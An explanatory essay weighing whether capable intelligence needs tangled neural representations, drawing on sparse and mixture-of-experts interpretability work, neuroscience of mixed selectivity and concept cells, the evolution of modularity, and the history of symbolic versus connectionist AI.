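Mixture-of-experts models already have neurons that are easier to read than those in ordinary models, although their designers were aiming for efficiency. Park and colleagues took this much further in *Monet* (2024), which has 262,144 tiny experts in each layer. They made this practical by building each expert from two halves, each chosen from a set of 512, which gives 512 × 512 combinations. Their largest model had about 4 billion weights and performed close to an ordinary model of the same size. Removing the experts associated with one subject lowered scores mainly on that subject. But experts that share halves are not fully separate, and even a specialised expert may not correspond to a single concept, let alone a single belief.

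Changing the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total into its output, requires even less redesign. *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) replaces the usual function with one that makes neurons in a layer compete:

output of neuron *i* = *x<sub>i</sub>* × *e*<sup>*x<sub>i</sub>*</sup> ÷ Σ *e*<sup>*x<sub>j</sub>*</sup>.

If four neurons have totals of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first outputs about 3.8 and the others output zero. If an equally strong pattern is spread evenly, so that all four have totals of 2, each outputs only 0.5. A feature therefore produces a stronger output if it uses one neuron than if it is spread across several.

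In blind tests, people quickly found a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons, up from 35%. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite the method as one that does not sacrifice language-modelling performance. The researchers tested it on models with up to about 50 billion weights, and the benefit was smaller in the largest ones. To preserve performance, they had to add a step that rescales the layer's output, which can amplify weak, spread-out patterns again. They found evidence that some features had become easier to read while others had become harder to detect.

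### A law, or an early attempt?

The methods that need little extra compute also constrain the network less. Steerling adds one readable layer near the output, experts divide the network without making each piece readable, and the new activation function only discourages sharing. Weight sparsity restricts almost every connection and needs by far the most compute. We would expect this pattern if tangling helps networks perform well, but weight sparsity also needs more compute for other reasons.

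Hardware is a large obstacle to training networks whose weights are mostly zero. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, including any zeros. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the chip wastes 999 of every 1,000 multiplications. According to Gao and colleagues, an H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its block-multiplying circuits and about 60 trillion on its other circuits, which can skip zeros. With one weight in 1,000 nonzero, skipping every zero would therefore make the multiplications about 60 times faster, even on the slower circuits. The researchers found the slower circuits more efficient when fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero, but their training method still needs dense calculations to decide which weights to keep.

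Better chips would not fully remove the inefficiency of running sparse networks. A chip that can send any weight to any multiplier needs space for the wiring, so it has room for fewer multipliers. Gao and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit on how efficiently chips can run sparse networks, but it does not limit what those networks can learn.

The training method is also immature and poorly understood. Many neurons in the sparse models stop doing anything useful, and the search for the best set of connections is crude. The team found a bug that made some weights become sparse too abruptly, but left it in because fixing it seemed to make the models slightly worse. Other methods also suggest that untangling a network need not reduce its performance. Kong and colleagues improved accuracy by dividing the same weights among more neurons, and unified factored organizers made small networks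 generalise sooner.

There is also evidence that tangling itself helps networks perform well, so removing it could make them worse. Liu and colleagues found that, at a fixed width, networks with more superposition had lower loss. In the sparse models, concepts in harder tasks were still spread over several parts that also did other jobs, and Gao and colleagues think a little sharing may be fundamentally useful. They also raise the possibility that there is no simple description of how capable models do complex things. If so, a network could be trained so that each connection is readable, but the whole would still be too complicated for a person to follow.

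The results so far support a real trade-off in networks of a fixed size, but they do not show a limit on how capable readable networks can become. A better test would train sparse and dense models at several scales and count only the multiplications that involve nonzero weights. If sparse models needed, say, five times as many multiplications to match dense ones at every scale, cheaper computing could make up for the difference. If the ratio kept growing with capability, that would be much stronger evidence that the trade-off is a law.

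## What do brains suggest about whether intelligence needs tangled representations?

The human brain is the only system that everyone agrees has human-level general intelligence, and nobody designed it to be readable. If its representations were tidy, that would show that an untangled design could be that intelligent. Brains look quite tangled in recordings from single neurons, but much more orderly in comparisons of whole regions.

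### Neurons that respond to combinations

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its activity depends on more than one variable, such as what an animal sees and what it is supposed to do about it. In linear mixed selectivity, the variables have separate effects that add up. Nonlinear mixed selectivity, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, allows a network to do things it otherwise couldn't.

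Suppose a British driver often visits France. Right turns cross oncoming traffic in Britain, and left turns cross it in France. Neuron R is on for right turns, and neuron F is on in France. A readout is a unit that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Here it has to detect turns that cross traffic, which happen when exactly one of the two neurons is on. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or.

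No choice of weights can do this. R and F are each on for one of the two turns that cross traffic and one of the two that don't. The totals in each pair therefore add up to the same amount, as with the apes and tools in the onion network, so the totals in one pair can't both be above the threshold while those in the other are both below it. Adding a neuron M, which is on only for right turns in France, solves the problem with a threshold of 0.5.

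| Turn | R | F | M | R + F − 2M | Crosses traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Right in Britain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Left in France | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Right in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

A neuron that simply added R and F together would not help, because the readout can already do that itself.

M is easy to read, since "right turn in France" describes it perfectly. Exclusive-or therefore requires a nonlinear combination, but the neuron that provides it can still be easy to read. But 20 yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations, far too many for each to have its own neuron if every other set of variables also needs a neuron per combination. A smaller population of neurons that respond to varied, arbitrary mixtures of variables can support many different distinctions, including some that become useful only later, but few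 of those neurons will be easy to describe.

In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues found evidence of such mixtures in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and short-term memory. They analysed 237 neurons from two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other. After a delay, it had to either recognise the same sequence or pick out the two objects in order. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two kinds of test, there were 24 conditions.

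There are nearly 17 million ways to sort 24 conditions into two labelled groups. Rigotti and colleagues estimated that a simple readout could produce essentially all of these groupings if it had enough neurons like the ones they recorded. With simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable, it could produce fewer than 256. To reach the largest populations, the researchers added artificial neurons, which they created by relabelling the objects in real recordings. They also checked whether each neuron responded to just one of the 24 conditions, which would have allowed just as many groupings and been much easier to interpret, but most neurons were active in too many conditions for that.

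When the monkeys made mistakes in the picking-out test, the number of possible sortings fell, although a readout could still identify both objects. The drop came from the nonlinear part of the mixing. This links mixing to good performance but doesn't prove that mixing is necessary, since a lapse of attention could have disrupted both.

Neuroscientists disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022), a review, describes linear mixing as marginal in real recordings. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (2022) found only limited nonlinear selectivity in the two brain areas it compared. Other monkey recordings, in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), included some neurons that responded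 only to a number or only to a decision, and others with various mixtures. Mixing is common enough to matter, but the evidence doesn't show that every neuron involved in thinking has to be mixed.

Even an accurate label for a neuron may be temporary. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded from macaque neurons that respond mainly to faces. These neurons started with a code suited to detecting a face, then rapidly switched together to one suited to telling individual faces apart. Averaging their activity over the whole period would misdescribe both codes.

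### Concept cells

Some neurons in the human brain are much easier to label. To find the source of a patient's epileptic seizures, surgeons sometimes put electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues used such electrodes to record neurons while patients looked at pictures. One neuron responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Researchers now call neurons like this concept cells.

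That does not mean the brain has one neuron per concept. If each neuron responded to only one of, say, 10,000 things a patient knows, then a session of perhaps a hundred pictures would activate only about one neuron in a hundred, but about one in seven responded. Although the researchers chose many pictures that the patients were likely to recognise, this suggests that each neuron also responds to things it was never tested on. For example, a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the TV series *Friends*. This kind of overlap follows meaning, like the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" in Prieto and colleagues' network.

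Like a language model's feature for hotels, a concept cell such as the Halle Berry neuron indicates a subject but not what the person believes about it. Concept cells are good evidence that a powerful learning system can have sparse, meaningful units, but not that anyone could find and edit a single proposition in a brain.

### Tidy directions in mixed populations

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) found that a population of mixed neurons can still represent its variables in an orderly way. Two monkeys learned to release a button when they saw either of two images and to keep holding it when they saw either of two others. Correct answers earned juice for only two of the four images. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for every image switched without warning. The monkeys worked out that all the rules had changed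 together. After seeing the new rule for one image, they did better than chance on images they hadn't yet seen since the switch.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. They wanted to know whether these neurons represented the hidden context, meaning which set of rules was in force, in a way that would carry over to new situations. They trained a readout to identify the context from the neurons' activity in some conditions, such as those with a reward, and tested it on conditions left out of training.

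The driving example shows what this test measures. Suppose M reaches only 0.5 on right turns in France, and a readout learns to tell France from Britain using right turns alone. If it puts its boundary halfway between the two cases, its weights are 1 for F and 0.5 for M, with a threshold of 0.625. Left turns then give totals of 1 in France and 0 in Britain, so the readout classifies both correctly without having trained on them. If M reached 2 instead, the readout would rely mostly on M and would classify left turns in France as British. So the country stays readable in new cases only when the nonlinear mixing is mild. A readout can still solve exclusive-or with mild mixing, but it needs a weight of −4 on M instead of −2, which makes it more sensitive to noise in M.

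The monkeys' neurons showed a similar compromise. The eight conditions can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. From activity before an image appeared, a readout could learn most of these splits, but very few carried over to conditions it hadn't been trained on. The splits that carried over best were by current context and by whether the last trial had brought a reward, in all three areas, and by the last action, in the two prefrontal areas. Few neurons responded to only one variable, so labelling neurons one at a time would have missed most of this structure. The variables could be read from directions in the neurons' combined activity, much like features in a language model.

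This order was also related to behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, a readout of the context generalised less well to untrained conditions in all three areas, although an ordinary readout identified the context about as accurately as on correct trials. Rigotti and colleagues had found that errors coincided with a loss of nonlinear mixing. Successful behaviour may therefore require both an orderly arrangement for generalising and some mixing for flexibility, and the two are compatible up to a point. The balance also changes from moment to moment. Just after an image appeared, a readout from one of the prefrontal areas could identify the context about 90% of the time, but it didn't generalise to untrained conditions at all.

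*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports recordings from several brain areas and found variables in this generalisable form in the hippocampus. Bernardi and colleagues also found it in an artificial network, which they trained by backpropagation to report whether handwritten digits were odd or even and whether they were above 4. A readout could learn all 35 groupings of the digits, but only the two the task used carried over to digits the readout had not been trained on. Ordinary training can evidently produce generalisable directions for the variables a task requires.

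### Specialised regions and widespread signals

At a larger scale, the brain has obvious divisions. The substantia nigra, a small structure in the midbrain, helps control movement, and the loss of its dopamine-producing neurons causes many symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Patches of the visual cortex respond mainly to faces, places or words, and these patches are in similar positions in most people.

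*Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (2026) analysed brain scans of people looking at natural images and found that each of these patches represents finer and broader distinctions as well as the category it responds to most. A label such as "face area" is correct but incomplete, as is the label "Titanic" for one of Cammarata's neurons.

The largest recordings so far also suggest that brain regions share many signals. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) reports recordings by 12 laboratories of 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas, made while 139 mice performed the same decision-making task. Signals about the image appeared briefly in the classical visual areas before spreading to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to rewards were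 widespread.

Finding information in a brain area does not show that the area uses it, just as with probes in artificial networks, so the map does not establish that every area helps make the decision. An area may, for example, receive signals about a movement so that it can ignore the resulting change in what the eyes see. To test whether an area contributes, researchers have to disable it and see what the animal can no longer do. The map does show that researchers can't assume a signal found in one region is absent from the others.

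### Why modules evolve

Modules are regions with dense connections inside them and fewer connections between them, and biologists disagree about why they evolve. They may evolve because modular networks adapt faster, since a mutation in one module doesn't affect the others. But natural selection favours what helps an animal now, so this long-term benefit may be too weak to create modules.

Simulations suggest several other causes. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved small networks toward a goal that kept changing, with each new goal combining the same sub-tasks differently. These networks became modular, while networks with a constant goal did not. Picbreeder's tidy networks also evolved without a fixed target. It is unclear, however, whether natural environments often recombine the same sub-tasks in this way.

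*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested a simpler explanation, that modules are a by-product of pressure to keep wiring short. A long nerve fibre takes material to build, energy to run and time to carry a signal. The networks received eight pixels as input and had to decide whether there was a target pattern on both the left and the right. In half of the experiments, only accuracy affected which networks reproduced. In the other half, shorter total wiring also helped, but it counted only a quarter of the time.

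| After 25,000 generations | Accuracy only | Accuracy and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that answers the left question perfectly and another that answers the right | 0% | 39% |

The last row is the most relevant to readability, because a person could label those two units and trust the labels. The modular networks were also easier to change. In a follow-up, the researchers took networks that answered perfectly and changed the question to whether there was a pattern on *either* side. Networks with a wiring penalty typically adapted in three generations, compared with 65 for the others.

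Highly accurate networks existed at almost every level of modularity, so selection for accuracy alone did not favor the modular ones. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that penalizing connections also led networks to evolve larger modules made of smaller ones.

Every connection in a brain uses resources, but ordinary training puts no comparable pressure on artificial networks to limit their connections. Limiting connections made OpenAI's weight-sparse models much less efficient, whereas a penalty on connections made the evolved networks more accurate. The difference is probably due to the tasks, because the evolved networks' eight-pixel input divides neatly into separate problems for the left and right halves, while most text can't be divided so neatly. On a task that required all eight pixels together, the penalty still increased modularity,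 but by less.

In other simulations, changing goals were evidently not enough by themselves to produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes gene networks whose target kept alternating. They did not become more modular under any of the initial settings, even when only half of the target changed. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, found that modules did appear in simulated gene networks when the networks had to produce new patterns of activity for particular conditions.

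### Do smarter animals have less specialised brains?

Readers of *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argued about this evidence in the comments. One commenter, who had spent years studying the brain, thought brains are easier to interpret than artificial networks at the level of whole systems, for two reasons. Structures such as the substantia nigra do the same job in nearly the same place across people and even species. Brains also have limited freedom to rewire themselves, whereas an artificial network can apparently put a function anywhere. The commenter doubted, for example, that a person with implanted electrodes could learn to hide fear from a neuroscientist by moving the activity to another part of the brain.

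1a3orn replied that the substantia nigra is more than half a billion years old and that most animals that have had one were not very clever. The animals we consider clever seem to have more undifferentiated tissue, such as the cerebral cortex, that can perform many functions. 1a3orn vaguely recalled that smart birds have something similar and predicted, without checking, that smart octopuses would too.

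The commenter thought this exaggerated the cortex's flexibility. In the commenter's analogy, a neuron with its inputs in San Diego and its output in Manhattan can move each end by a few houses but can't connect to Washington instead. Another reader objected that artificial networks also have completely fixed wiring, yet learn a huge variety of functions just by changing the strengths of their connections. That is a good objection to the argument from fixed wiring, but it doesn't explain why the same functions end up in the same places in different people.

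Comparative neuroscience supports only part of 1a3orn's claim. The cortex makes up a larger share of brain mass in people than in mice. But by Herculano-Houzel's counts, it contains only about 19% of a person's neurons, a share similar to that in many other mammals. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, whose circuitry is among the most uniform in the brain. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, nearly all of them in its cerebellum, so a lot of uniform tissue is not enough for human-like intelligence.

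The total number of cortical neurons fits the claim better. People have about 16 billion, roughly three times as many as elephants. In 2016, Olkowicz and colleagues found that large parrots and members of the crow family have at least as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys with much bigger brains. So 1a3orn was probably right that clever birds have a lot of comparable tissue. Octopuses have a large lobe of small, similar neurons that is important for learning, but researchers have counted neurons in too few species to test the prediction properly.

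However, the larger human cortex seems to be at least as specialised as the mouse cortex. Neuroscientists usually divide a mouse's cortex into a few dozen areas, whereas a widely used map from 2016 divides each half of the human cortex into 180. These figures depend partly on the mapping method, but they suggest that the human cortex has many distinct areas rather than being one large undifferentiated sheet.

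The commenter's alternative, that people became more intelligent by expanding the prefrontal cortex in particular, is also disputed. By one count, the prefrontal cortex has about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both people and other primates, but a study of its volume found that it takes up a larger share of the cortex in people than in chimpanzees or macaques.

Mriganka Sur and colleagues found direct evidence that cortical tissue can change function when they rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles and formed a map of those angles, as they do in the visual cortex, though the map was less orderly. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, another forum post, argues that the brain is mostly a single flexible learning system rather than a collection of evolved modules.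 The ferret results support that view of the cortex early in life, but the less orderly map suggests that each region is also partly suited to its usual function from the start.

The two sides of the forum exchange disagreed less than they seemed to, and neither proposed a system that a person could read one belief at a time. The commenter wanted AI systems made of large learned matrices, joined in fixed ways with deliberate bottlenecks between them. 1a3orn agreed that such systems would be easier to interpret, for instance if the part that models the world and the part that judges outcomes did not train each other. But 1a3orn expected a limit to how modular they could become.

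### What evolution can and cannot show

1a3orn begins the argument for connectionism by imagining a world where only large networks of simple units can be intelligent. Intelligent animals there would evolve bigger heads even if this made childbirth dangerous, and flying animals would pack smaller neurons into a light skull. Our world fits that description. But it would also look this way if readable intelligence were possible and evolution had no route to it, so the observation is at most weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

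Intelligence in people, crows and octopuses also evolved less independently than it seems. All three probably inherited nerve cells from a distant common ancestor, and evolution built on those cells. Their success is good evidence that networks of neurons can become intelligent in more than one arrangement, but it doesn't amount to three separate tests of neurons against some other kind of component.

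Brains also have to meet requirements that an engineer can ignore. A brain has to grow from a single cell, and the human genome, with about 3 billion letters, is far too short to list some 100 trillion connections. Most of the details must therefore come from general rules of growth and from experience. An engineer can store every connection in a file, copy it and inspect it. Animals also gained no evolutionary advantage from having beliefs that an outside observer could read or edit, so the lack of such brains, like the lack of large animals with wheels, is weak evidence that the design couldn't work.

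The same caution applies to the orderly parts of the brain. Concept cells, tidy directions and specialised regions show that an intelligent system can be much less tangled than the worst case, but every known brain combines them with a lot of mixing. No known brain is fully readable, so evidence that a fully readable intelligence is possible would have to come from machines.

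## Has a design made of separate, readable parts ever matched a learned network?

Designs made of separate, readable parts have matched learned networks at many particular jobs. Programs that people wrote by hand, and can read line by line, have chosen antibiotics as well as specialists and beaten the world chess champion. But no such program has come near today's networks across the whole range of human tasks. People disagree about whether that failure reveals a limit of readable designs.

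"Human-like general intelligence" here means breadth, learning and reliability. A system has breadth if it can do most of what an educated adult can, including tasks nobody prepared it for. It learns if it can pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples. It is reliable if it rarely fails at easy versions of tasks it can usually do. A pocket calculator is more reliable at arithmetic than any person or language model, but it has no breadth and can't learn. Language models have great breadth and can learn many tasks from a prompt, though McCoy and colleagues note that training these models takes far more language than a child hears.

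### Where hand-written programs succeed

MYCIN, a program written at Stanford University in the 1970s, chose antibiotics using several hundred rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A doctor could ask why it had reached a conclusion and see the rules behind it. In 1979, Yu and colleagues tested it on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists judged treatment plans from MYCIN and from five specialists on the medical faculty, without knowing the source of each plan. They found MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the faculty specialists.

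In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that people had largely designed. Neural networks of the time could not compete at such tasks. Minsky had judged in 1990 that they were far weaker than symbolic programs at goal-based reasoning, parsing and causal analysis.

These programs lacked breadth. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote that MYCIN recommended only two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of diarrhoea long before then. MYCIN had no rule about the diarrhoea because its developers expected a doctor to know about it.

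### Does thought need separate parts?

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argue that networks, not symbolic programs, must fall short. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they call systematicity. They contrast this with learning a language from a phrase book, where a tourist can memorise one sentence without knowing how to say the other. Systematicity follows if thoughts consist of reusable parts, as sentences consist of words, but nothing guarantees it if each thought is a separate pattern in a network. They conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts, though a network could implement a symbolic mind.

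Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) stress in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that the argument is about explanation as well as behaviour. A language with two names and one transitive verb has only four sentences, and a program could handle all four from a list. But a grammar would explain why every speaker should know all four and not just three, which the list doesn't.

Symbols alone do not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that a machine with symbols for John, Mary and loving could represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that a programmer could build such a system, but point out that it would need an extra rule to stop it from representing the second case, so symbolic systems are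 systematic by default.

Smolensky replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn by showing how a distributed code can have parts. The difficulty is that adding up the patterns for the words loses their order, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" get the same code. His solution was to multiply each word's pattern by a pattern for its role in the sentence. Suppose John is (1, 1) and Mary is (1, −1), while the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Multiplying each number in the name by each number in the role gives four numbers:

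| | As subject | As object |
|---|---|---|
| John | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Mary | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, −1, 1) |

Adding the two relevant patterns gives (2, 0, 0, 2) for "John loves Mary" and (2, 0, 0, −2) for "Mary loves John". The example leaves out the verb because it is the same in both. A later unit checks whether John is the subject by taking the dot product of the sentence's code with (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives 4 for the first sentence and 0 for the second. The network can recover who loves whom even though no single number stands for John.

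Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, objected that if the vectors merely encode a sentence's structure, that structure explains systematicity without causing anything. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, concluded instead that such networks would be symbolic systems after all, in an unfamiliar form.

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, have since found that trained language models use codes close to these. They subtracted the pattern for one word in its role from a model's activations and added another pattern in its place. Across 31 kinds of edit, this changed the behaviour of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, as intended about 90% of the time. The parts therefore have effects of their own, which weakens Fodor's objection.

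The match is only approximate, and the researchers conclude that networks come close to being symbol systems but don't fully qualify. In one test, they trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from a language model's activations at the full stop. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences perfectly from activations in the middle of GPT-OSS, and 96% when those activations were adjusted to follow the equation exactly. For this task, at least, the deviations from the equation hurt performance rather than helping it.

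Fodor and Pylyshyn may therefore be right that thought needs reusable parts. But engineers don't necessarily have to build those parts in, because training can produce something close to them. The learned parts aren't easy to see, and McCoy and colleagues had to guess which roles a model might use before they could test for them.

### How well do networks recombine what they know?

Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that they had met the challenge with a small network trained on many invented languages. In these languages, some nonsense words stand for colours and others for operations, such as repeating a colour three times. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network on 100 random phrases, trying every assignment of words to colours. It was always right on 51 phrases and always wrong on 25. On the other 24, its answer was right for some assignments and wrong for others. The network had trained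 on rules with outputs two to eight colours long, and it could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or even once. When the researchers trained a version without rules whose outputs were four colours long, it could not reliably learn those either.

Other networks built for one purpose have similar trouble. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) trained networks to turn one grid of numbers into another by shifting rows and columns and rotating blocks. The largest network solved 80% of ordinary test puzzles, but only 55% of a set that included combinations of moves that partly cancel each other, and 16% of the longest puzzles in that set. Performance recovered when the researchers limited how much the moves interfered, so the network had evidently learned the moves without learning how they combine.

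The gap is clearest in robots. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) tested four robot-control models on picking up objects and placing them. Average success ranged from 89% to 97% on combinations of skills the models had seen demonstrated, and from 2% to 51% on new combinations of the same skills in the same scene.

Variety in training seems to matter more than quantity. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that vision networks handled new combinations better after training on a wider range of combinations, but not after training on more examples of the same ones. That may be why large language models, which train on extremely varied text, do better than small specialised networks.

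*CombEval* (2026) gave language models counting problems in two wordings. GPT-5.1 solved 82% of the problems in the standard wording but only 74% in both wordings. GPT-5.5 solved 93% in the standard wording and 92% in both, so rewording hardly affected it. Even the best models became less accurate as operations nested more deeply. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on basic skills helped little with tasks that needed skills the model had not practised. This is a weaker criticism, because neither people nor models can recombine skills they lack.

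Structured codes do not guarantee success on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may form such codes only for combinations that appeared in its training data. In an earlier experiment they discuss, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that networks still lack a human-like ability to combine known parts in new ways. But people do this imperfectly too. Griffiths and colleagues cite experiments in which people took shortcuts instead of strictly following rules, and networks trained to combine rules predicted those responses better than purely symbolic models did. Human-like intelligence should therefore be judged against human performance rather than perfect rule-following. The robots clearly fall short of that standard, while the best language models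 come much closer.

### Near misses and colliding rules

Minsky thought that purely symbolic systems had serious faults of their own. A logical rule applies only when its conditions match exactly. If a rule classifies anything with feathers, wings and a beak as a bird, it does not apply to a plucked chicken, which meets only two of the three conditions. A network can add up the evidence instead. If each feature counts for one point and two points are enough, the network classifies the chicken as a bird. It also classifies a plastic duck as a bird, so adding up evidence isn't always better. But exceptions like the plucked chicken are common, and Minsky argued that any general statement about the world is only shorthand for something that is likely to be useful in a certain context.

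The usual remedy is to add a rule for each exception. Minsky says this works well at first, but each new rule is more likely than the last to interact with the others in unexpected ways. A library program might have one rule that children never pay fines and another that anyone who loses a book pays for it. Each rule seems sensible on its own, but they conflict when a child loses a book. Any two rules could conflict, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rules.

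XCON, one of the most successful expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), shows how much work this takes. Digital Equipment Corporation used it to configure its customers' computers. In 1987, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that it had more than 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That many rules form about 19 million pairs, and although most pairs never interact, the staff had to find those that did. XCON was still worth the effort because it did a valuable job in a narrow field where mistakes were easy to recognise.

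Cyc was a much more ambitious attempt to give a symbolic system breadth. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to supply the common sense that programs like MYCIN lacked. His staff wrote everyday knowledge in formal logic, such as that people stop buying things after they die. They divided these facts into contexts to prevent contradictions. For example, "Vampires do not exist" belongs in the ordinary world, and "Dracula is a vampire" belongs in a context for fiction. But the program then has to decide which context applies, and that again requires judging what resembles what.

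In a 2025 history of Cyc, Yuxi Liu estimates that the project took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million and accumulated some 30 million assertions. That is about 60 assertions per person per working day. Cyc had some commercial uses, but it never reached the stage Lenat had hoped for in the 1990s, of learning mostly by reading. It was also less transparent than its design suggests, because predicting what 30 million assertions imply together is much harder than reading any one of them.

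### What the history of AI favours

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, drew a general lesson from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped in the short term, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually overtook those programs.

Sutton argues against relying on knowledge that people enter by hand, but he does not favour networks over symbols as such. He names learning and search as two methods that benefit from more computing power, and Deep Blue's search was symbolic. A system that discovered its own readable rules and kept improving with more computing power would fit his lesson.

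1a3orn's *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* comes closer to a claim about readable designs. Its examples include image recognition, speech transcription and translation, where networks quickly overtook specialised systems that engineers had spent years building. Two of the best-known cases only partly support the claim. In 2012, a network won a photo classification contest with an error rate of 15.3% on the standard measure, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. But the runner-up was not readable either. It used hand-designed features, then trained a classifier on a very long list of numbers.

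Translation is a better example. Google's older system used learned tables of phrases and their likely translations, which a person could read line by line. When Wu and colleagues replaced it with a neural network in 2016, errors on simple sentences fell by an average of 60%. Both systems had learned from data, but the tangled one translated these sentences better than the fairly readable one.

The economist Robin Hanson offers a possible reason in *A Tangled Task Future*. He argues that brains integrate their many tools far better than nearly all software does. Engineers divide software into modules because coordinating everything would be too much work, and the divisions often match those of the organisation that wrote it. As circumstances change, the software gets harder to modify, until it is easier to start again. Evolution could fit only so many tools into a skull, but it had a very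 long time to search for good ways to connect them.

Suppose a car's vision module sends its planning module a list of where the pedestrians are. If the list leaves out that one of them is looking at her phone, the planner cannot allow for it. An engineer can add entries for phones, headphones and dogs on long leads, but has to think of each one. A network trained as a whole can pass along whatever information is useful, but that information has no labels.

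Hanson compares brains with software that people write, and he supports the comparison with general observations, not measurements. The comparison also doesn't show that a well-integrated system has to be unreadable, and one of his own examples suggests otherwise. When a programmer replaces a pattern repeated in several places with one shared routine, the program becomes more connected and also easier to change.

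### Did networks stop improving, as Minsky expected?

Minsky did not think networks would win either. In 1990 he predicted that homogeneous, distributed systems would work well up to a point and then start to fail on larger problems. He expected their opacity to slow their learning unless a system could "crystallize its knowledge into lucid representations" of new sub-concepts. He was careful not to say how large a network would have to be before it failed, and allowed that the limit might be high enough for most purposes.

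Networks have since grown from thousands of weights to trillions without stalling, and they now solve problems of the kind he thought would need symbolic reasoning. One recent example concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. The task is to decide whether any setting of a group of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition can be satisfied in up to three ways. Trying every setting of *n* variables takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every method needs exponentially many steps on the hardest cases, at least about 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for some fixed number *c* above zero. Many other results in computer science relied on it.

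OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, after an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than *n*, so it eventually falls below *cn* for every positive constant *c*. Finding such an algorithm takes goal-directed reasoning, one of the areas where Minsky had judged networks far weaker than symbolic programs.

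One defense of his forecast is that today's models aren't the homogeneous networks he had in mind. He complained that those networks lacked short-term memory, so they could not set a problem aside, work on part of it and return. Attention lets a model use information from earlier tokens, and written reasoning gives it somewhere to store partial results. He had said that more short-term memory would remove this obstacle, and it seems to have done so.

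The other defence is that networks kept improving because they met Minsky's condition and formed lucid sub-concepts. The evidence for this includes the readable features and role patterns inside language models, and the edits that change behaviour as intended. But "lucid" could mean either usable by other parts of the system or readable by a person. Minsky needed sub-concepts that were lucid in the first sense, and a person may still be unable to read those. Networks have clearly formed many reusable concepts, and people can read some of them.

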